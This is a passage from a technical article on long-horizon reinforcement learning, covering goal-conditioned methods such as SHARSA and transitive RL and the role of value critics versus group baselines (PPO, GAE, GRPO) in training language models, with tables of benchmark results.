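3. A second imitation model chooses actions to reach the subgoal.

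Double SHARSA also samples 32 actions and uses another value function to choose among them. The table shows success rates in per cent after five million training steps, with a billion transitions for the cubes and puzzles and 100 million for the maze.

| Method | Shorter horizon for | Cubes | Puzzle 4×5 | Puzzle 4×6 | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| IQL | – | 0 | 19 | 12 | 17 |
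| Contrastive RL | – | 0 | 19 | 12 | 76 |
| SAC+BC | – | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| n-step SAC+BC | values | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
| Hierarchical imitation | policy | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| Hierarchical IQL | policy | 22 | 10 | 10 | 76 |
| SHARSA | both | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | both | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

The two versions of SAC+BC use the same networks and, apart from the longer returns, the same training objective, so comparing them gives good evidence that the value horizon matters in the puzzles and the maze. On the cubes, however, longer returns alone left the score at zero, while hierarchical imitation reached 27% without learning any values. SHARSA scored 36% there with 100 million transitions, but no better than 27% with a billion.

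No method mastered all four tasks. On the cubes, two of the five goals remained almost completely unsolved, and no method solved the fifth goal of the larger puzzle. SHARSA also shortens the horizon only by a fixed factor, so the problem would return on a long enough task.

### Divide and conquer

Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, tried to remove this limit by joining short routes into longer ones. If every move is deterministic and d(s,g) is the smallest number of steps from s to g, then going through an intermediate state w can't be shorter than the best route:

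d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

With a reward of 1 on arrival, V\*(s,g) = γᵈ, where d stands for d(s,g). Adding distances therefore means multiplying values, which suggests the update

V(s,g) ← max over w of V(s,w)V(w,g)

Each round doubles the length of the routes whose values have been estimated, so twelve rounds extend the estimates from single steps to routes of 4,096 steps. One-step TD needs about 4,096 rounds to cover the same length, and 64-step TD needs 64.

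With a neural network, the maximum over all possible w would select overestimated values. Transitive RL therefore considers only states that lie between s and g on a recorded trajectory. It replaces the maximum with the asymmetric loss that IQL uses, and gives short segments more weight. The success rates with a billion transitions were:

| Value learning | Maze | Puzzle 4×5 | Puzzle 4×6 |
|---|---|---|---|
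| One-step TD | 3 | 19 | 13 |
| Complete returns | 79 | 47 | 37 |
| Transitive RL | 79 | 97 | 51 |

Transitive RL also matched n-step TD with the best n for each task, without tuning n. But in the maze, it did no better than complete returns. The study left out the cubes because no method without a hierarchical policy had made progress on them.

A logarithmic number of rounds doesn't guarantee a logarithmic error, because each new estimate inherits the errors of both halves. If E(k) is the error in a distance of k steps and each fit adds b, then E(2k) = 2E(k) + b. With exact single steps, this gives (k−1)b for a route of k steps, which is no better than one-step TD. Divide and conquer does better if short distances are easier to fit than long ones. The table compares the errors, in steps, for a goal 4,096 steps away:

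| Error added by each fit | One-step TD | 64-step TD | Divide and conquer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 steps at any distance | 41 | 0.64 | 41 |
| 0.01% of the distance | 839 | 13.3 | 4.9 |

The accuracy of the short segments is therefore crucial. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, split each segment at its midpoint, split the halves again, and train on the shortest pieces first. In a controlled experiment, their method's errors grew much more slowly with distance than those of standard updates. On five of the hardest tasks in the same benchmark, its average success rate was 64%, compared with 55% for the best earlier method. But the method also uses n-step TD to combine parts of different trajectories, and performance fell when they removed either n-step TD or the recursive splitting.

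*GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two other weaknesses of transitive RL. First, transitive RL treats lucky outcomes as if the agent could choose them. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability, and the goal is one step from A but ten from B. At γ = 0.99, the action's true value is (0.99² + 0.99¹¹)/2 = 0.938, but the transitive update converges to 0.99² = 0.980, and more data doesn't correct this. Second, transitive RL provides no target for a state and a goal that never appear on the same trajectory. *GTRL* fixes both problems by adding a one-step TD target, which averages over outcomes and doesn't need an intermediate state.

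It is also unclear how to extend divide and conquer from goal-reaching tasks to tasks with ordinary rewards. In *RL without TD learning*, Park (2025) calls this perhaps the most important open question.

### Coverage, unseen actions and distant goals

Poor coverage could also explain some of the failures. The check with fewer objects doesn't rule this out, because the number of situations grows quickly with the number of objects. The larger puzzle has 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) light patterns, with 24 possible presses in each. A billion transitions contain only about 10 million presses, so they cover at most 2.5% of the combinations. An agent has to generalise to the rest, which may be why the puzzle's fifth goal remained unsolved. But coverage can't explain why longer returns raised SAC+BC's score on the smaller puzzle from 16% to 71%, since the data were the same.

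Longer returns also reduce how often the target uses the value of an action missing from the data, so part of their benefit could come from less extrapolation error. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because IQL never evaluates unseen actions during value learning and still did poorly on the puzzles.

A test from October 2026 suggests a separate problem in the policy. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) gave trained policies a perfect planner that supplied nearby subgoals, so the policies never had to reach a distant goal on their own. Imitation policies still did much worse if their training had included more distant goals. The drop was smaller for policies trained with reinforcement learning. Pure imitation uses no value function, so errors in value backups can't explain the imitation policies' drop.

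In Zhou and colleagues' explanation, a distant goal gives less information about what to do now. If a robot has to move three objects and the data contain every order equally often, the final arrangement doesn't show which object to move first, but the arrangement after one move does. A policy trained mostly on distant goals may therefore learn to ignore the goal, even when it is close. In the experiments, the policies' actions did become less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the current state. Training long-horizon policies to match the sensitivities of a short-horizon policy improved performance across 16 environments, especially with many objects. This fits the result on the cubes, where a hierarchical policy helped and longer returns alone did not.

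Factors other than distance also matter. Performance could stay high when training included some distant goals but favoured near ones, and adding unrelated goals hurt every method.

### Can better tuning replace a shorter horizon?

Work on scaling laws suggests that some failures of large value networks come from poor settings. In *Scaling Laws for Value-Based RL*, Fu, Rybkin and Kumar (2025) studied agents that collect their own data and found that the data needed to reach a given score falls predictably with larger networks and more updates per sample, if the batch size is right. The best batch size falls with more updates per sample and rises with network size, up to a limit. Small networks produce poor TD targets, and large batches make these networks fit those targets more closely. Increasing only the updates per sample took 11% more data than the best combination of the two, and increasing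 only the network size took 26% more.

This exposes a gap in the evidence for the horizon explanation, since Park and colleagues mostly varied the network size, batch size and learning rate one at a time. It doesn't refute the explanation, because a law for how much data a method needs to reach a score applies only to scores the method can reach. Fu and colleagues also mention the plateau on long-horizon tasks.

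Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, made similar predictions for an on-policy actor-critic method in two games. They used small runs to predict good settings for runs with ten times as much computation, and used the resulting laws to guide a run with 100 times as much. In Craftax, one of the games, the best network size did not always rise with computation, and they argue that such laws need not exist for every environment. Tuning one-step learning in this joint way on the four robot tasks would directly test the horizon explanation.

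## Language models: estimating value token by token

A language model that writes a solution of 10,000 tokens (words and word fragments) also has a long horizon, because it makes 10,000 choices and usually receives one reward at the end. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. The next state is the current state with that token appended, so transitions are deterministic. Responses have a maximum length, so the return stays finite even without discounting (γ = 1).

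If a program marks the final answer right (1) or wrong (0), V(s) is the probability that the model succeeds when it continues from s. Here is how V might change over a solution that ends correctly:

| Step | V before | V after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation correctly | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Wrongly rejects a valid solution | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Checks the work and restores the solution | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.7 |
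| States the correct answer | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |

Each change is the step's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better the step is than the model's average choice at that point. The four advantages add up to 0.5, which is the outcome minus the starting value.

V can change just as sharply in real solutions. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated V by sampling many continuations from points along a model's solutions. In one solution, V fell by 0.992 when the model wrote "The only solution is x=0".

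### How a critic enters training

Policy-gradient methods make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. For a response with tokens yₜ, the update follows

Σₜ Aₜ ∇log π(yₜ|sₜ)

Setting every Aₜ to the final reward R gives the right update on average, but a very noisy one. Subtracting a baseline b(s) reduces the noise. It leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1:

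Σ_y π(y|s) b(s) ∇log π(y|s) = b(s) ∇Σ_y π(y|s) = 0

In PPO, the baseline is the critic's estimate V̂(s). The critic is usually a copy of the language model that outputs a number instead of a token.

PPO computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015. With γ = 1 and the TD error δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ), the estimate is

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

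At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and leave R − V̂(sₜ). In the example, the mistaken second step gets a credit of 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 because the model recovered. But the model recovers only one time in ten, and the other nine times the credit is −0.7. The average credit is −0.6, which is correct, but estimating it takes many samples. The critic's errors add noise without biasing the average, because V̂(sₜ) doesn't depend on the token chosen next.

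At λ = 0, the credit is the change in V̂, so a single sample gives −0.6 if the critic is accurate. If the critic puts the value after the mistake at 0.75, the credit is +0.05 every time, and scoring more samples with the same critic doesn't correct the error.

When responses are long, results are very sensitive to λ. The final reward has a weight of λᵏ in the advantage of a token k steps before the end. At λ = 0.95 and k = 1,000, that is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the outcome affects the advantages of early tokens only through the critic. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) tried λ = 0.999888, which keeps about 40% of the final reward's weight over 8,192 tokens. It gave clearly higher rewards than λ = 1 in a test with two runs per setting. Many earlier studies compared λ = 1 only with much smaller values and would have missed this improvement.

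Researchers often train the critic on final outcomes. This avoids bootstrapping, so the critic can't diverge as TD does on Baird's star. The regression is still hard, because each response provides one pass-or-fail outcome for thousands of states, most of which never occur again.

### Using a group of answers as the baseline

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. It samples several answers to each prompt and computes

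A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

for every token of an answer. Some versions leave out the division. If three of eight answers are correct, each token in a correct answer then gets 0.625 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.375.

Using a group average instead of a critic saves a lot of memory. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that a critic is typically a full-sized language model, which doubles the memory requirement. A group average also needs no training and can't lag behind the policy.

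The cost is that good and bad steps in the same answer get the same credit. This isn't a bias, since any baseline that ignores the current answer gives the right average update, and including the answer's own reward only rescales it. But it leaves more noise. With a baseline b, the mean squared advantage in a state is

V(1−V) + (V−b)²

After the mistake in the example, V is 0.1. An accurate critic gives 0.09, while a group average of 0.5 gives 0.25, nearly three times as much.

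Groups have other drawbacks. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers in a group are wrong about 66% of the time, and the model learns nothing from that group. Training also has to wait for the slowest answer. And groups can't be used when each prompt allows only one attempt, as with feedback from live users.

In games, random play can also replace a trained critic. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of a position in 2048 or Sokoban by playing on from it with random moves, because the language model, at 3–6 seconds per move, was too slow to use for this. These are the random policy's values, so they give only a rough estimate of how well the model itself would do.

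### What ordinary critics learn

A critic's theoretical advantage depends on how accurately it estimates value at different points within a response, and several 2026 studies found little such accuracy. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and tested value estimates at about 5,000 points in solutions to 1,000 maths problems. They compared the estimates with reference values, each calculated from 20 continuations from that point. The average error was 0.161 for a PPO critic on data it had not trained on, and 0.164 when the estimate was simply the average result of 40 answers to the same problem. The critic had therefore learned little more than how hard each problem was. Part of each error comes from noise in the reference values, whose standard error can reach 0.11.

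Wang and colleagues measured how often a PPO critic's estimates moved in the right direction between points in a solution. The estimates did so 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, which is no better than chance.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this problem value flattening and trace it partly to the loss. Every token in a response has the same target R. If v̄ is the average of the critic's T estimates vₜ, then

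(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation in the value estimates within a response. The true V still minimises the expected loss over all responses, but the penalty can make variation harder to learn from limited data. Neighbouring states also share nearly all their text, so their updates are nearly identical.

In one study, training the critic on only three well-separated tokens per response cut its squared error by 36% at a point 30% of the way through a response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. It also improved the policies of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

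### Critics that reason

A standard critic has to judge a partial solution in one pass through the network. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that some value functions are too complex for this, however large the network is. Their argument relies on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. To test it, they trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed policy, repeating the training ten times at each size. Larger standard critics were hardly more accurate, and the results varied sharply between runs.

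The alternative critic writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its error was lower than a standard critic's at every model size, and fell as the model grew. When picking the best of eight possible next steps, it was right 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the standard critic and 12.5% for chance.

In full training on maths problems, the average score on six benchmarks was 51.9% with the reasoning critic, 50.4% with a pretrained standard critic and 50.2% with GRPO. The gain came mostly from two small competition sets, and each training step used about 2.1 times the resources of an ordinary PPO step. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that reasoning improves value estimates than that it justifies the extra resources.

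### Critics with extra information

A critic is needed only in training, so it can use information that the policy doesn't have, such as the correct answer. The update at λ = 1 remains unbiased if this information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. A reference solution meets this condition, but later feedback on the same response doesn't.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested such privileged critics on a 4-billion-parameter model in four experiments, with two or three runs per method. They used λ = 1 throughout, so a critic could help only by reducing noise. Training with the privileged critic gave the highest reward in all four experiments. Its largest gain over an ordinary critic was on Sudoku, where it was given the completed grid and didn't have to work out whether a partial grid could still be solved. In a task about predicting program inputs and outputs, its only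 extra information was the other answers in the group and their rewards. It still did better than using the group average as the baseline, while the ordinary critic did slightly worse.

They also tried a mixed baseline called Tether:

b = (1−ρ) × average of the other answers + ρV̂

Training starts at ρ = 0, and ρ rises if the critic helps predict rewards. Each batch uses a ρ fitted to earlier batches, which keeps the baseline independent of the current answers. Tether beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested but did worse than the group average on Sudoku.

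### Keeping up with the policy and the solution

The correct values change whenever training changes the policy, so Shan and colleagues include the policy's size and recent success rate in the critic's prompt. This lowered the trained critic's squared error from 0.058 to 0.051. GPT-5, a much stronger model that was not trained as a critic, had an error of 0.129 even with this information. Skill at maths is evidently not enough to predict how often a particular weaker model will succeed.

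Another approach is to update the critic more often than the policy. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) updated the critic twice for each policy update. When they updated it only once, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.0% on the AIME 2025 maths competition and from 74.8% to 69.8% on a harder set.

TPPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, aims to follow changes in value along a response. By Bayes' rule, each token changes the log-odds of success by

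log [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ]

A token that is four times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones raises V from 0.5 to 0.8. TPPO's critic outputs one such change per token and adds them up. On an 8-billion-parameter model, TPPO's average maths accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 37.5% for PPO and 38.5% for GRPO.

Better tracking may not explain the whole gain. With a fixed policy, the new critic got the direction of change right only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. The choice of loss also mattered, since the new critic performed badly when trained with squared error.

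### Starting with an untrained critic

A bad critic can ruin a policy early in training. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate phone apps. With a randomly initialised critic, the policy collapsed immediately. Returns lay between 0 and 1, but the critic's initial estimates could fall outside this range. If the critic estimates 3 and the response succeeds with a return of 1, the advantage at λ = 1 is −2, so training makes that response less likely.

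Training the critic for 30 steps before changing the policy prevented the collapse. Setting the critic's initial output to 0.1 everywhere also prevented it, and let the policy start learning immediately. *T1* (2026), which trained an agent for command-line tasks, likewise trained its critic on a full pass through a training set before changing the policy.

Beechey and colleagues also studied episodes cut short by events such as system crashes. Assuming a future value of zero led to faster learning and a higher final success rate than using the critic's estimate, which is what the learner should do in theory. This result may depend on their choice of eight tasks with low initial success rates, where zero was close to the true value.

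### Poor critics or a poor fit?

One explanation for the move to GRPO is that value learning is a poor fit for language models. Rewards are sparse, states rarely repeat, and it is easy to sample more answers to the same prompt. The other explanation is that researchers built their critics poorly.

Much of the 2026 evidence supports the second explanation, because changing the critic often changed the result. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, 2026) found that a standard critic predicted outcomes worse than a constant would. Under the paper's new rule for assigning credit, replacing that critic raised accuracy from 55.2% to 61.4% over five runs, while GRPO reached 53.8%. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) combined several fixes, such as keeping estimates within the possible range of rewards. Using one response per prompt, its method matched or beat group methods on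 models with up to 30 billion parameters, but the comparison did not count the critic's extra computation.

Hou and colleagues provide the evidence at the largest scale. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on each response as soon as it was finished, using a critic they had pretrained on a large dataset. GRPO used the same batch size and the same rule for discarding outdated tokens:

| Benchmark | GRPO | With critic |
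|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 27.0% | 29.8% |

The method was then used to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters. This shows that critics are practical at that size, but Hou and colleagues report no comparison with GRPO at that size.

Two later studies qualify the result. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without the pretrained critic, which is not public. In that reproduction, GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning, while training with a critic started slowly but did better on tasks with many turns. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) showed that training with one response per prompt doesn't require a critic. It trained a 30-billion-parameter model stably for 1,450 updates, using the average reward of the batch as the baseline.

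Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, offer a way to reconcile these findings, based on more than 1,200 training runs. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a method's average update and the true gradient, and let ν measure its noise. With B responses per batch, the expected cosine is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose a critic gives c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while a group average gives c = 1 and ν = 400. The critic's updates point closer to the true gradient for batches below about 430 responses. Above that, the group average's updates are closer, because a larger batch removes noise but not the bias from bootstrapping.

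In the training runs, PPO's lead over GRPO disappeared as batches grew. On maths problems, the best PPO version led by 1.9–2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but GRPO led or tied at 1,024 and 4,096. On command-line tasks, which take many turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. At large batch sizes, PPO with lighter bootstrapping usually kept up with GRPO, while heavily bootstrapped PPO usually fell behind.

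A well-built critic is therefore most useful when generating responses takes a lot of computation. On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 responses per batch matched GRPO with 512 and used about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours instead of 342). With 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO and used 18–29% less computation. The critics had access to reference solutions or grading tests, which may account for part of PPO's lead. The command-line results also come from only one training run per setting, on a 4-billion-parameter model.
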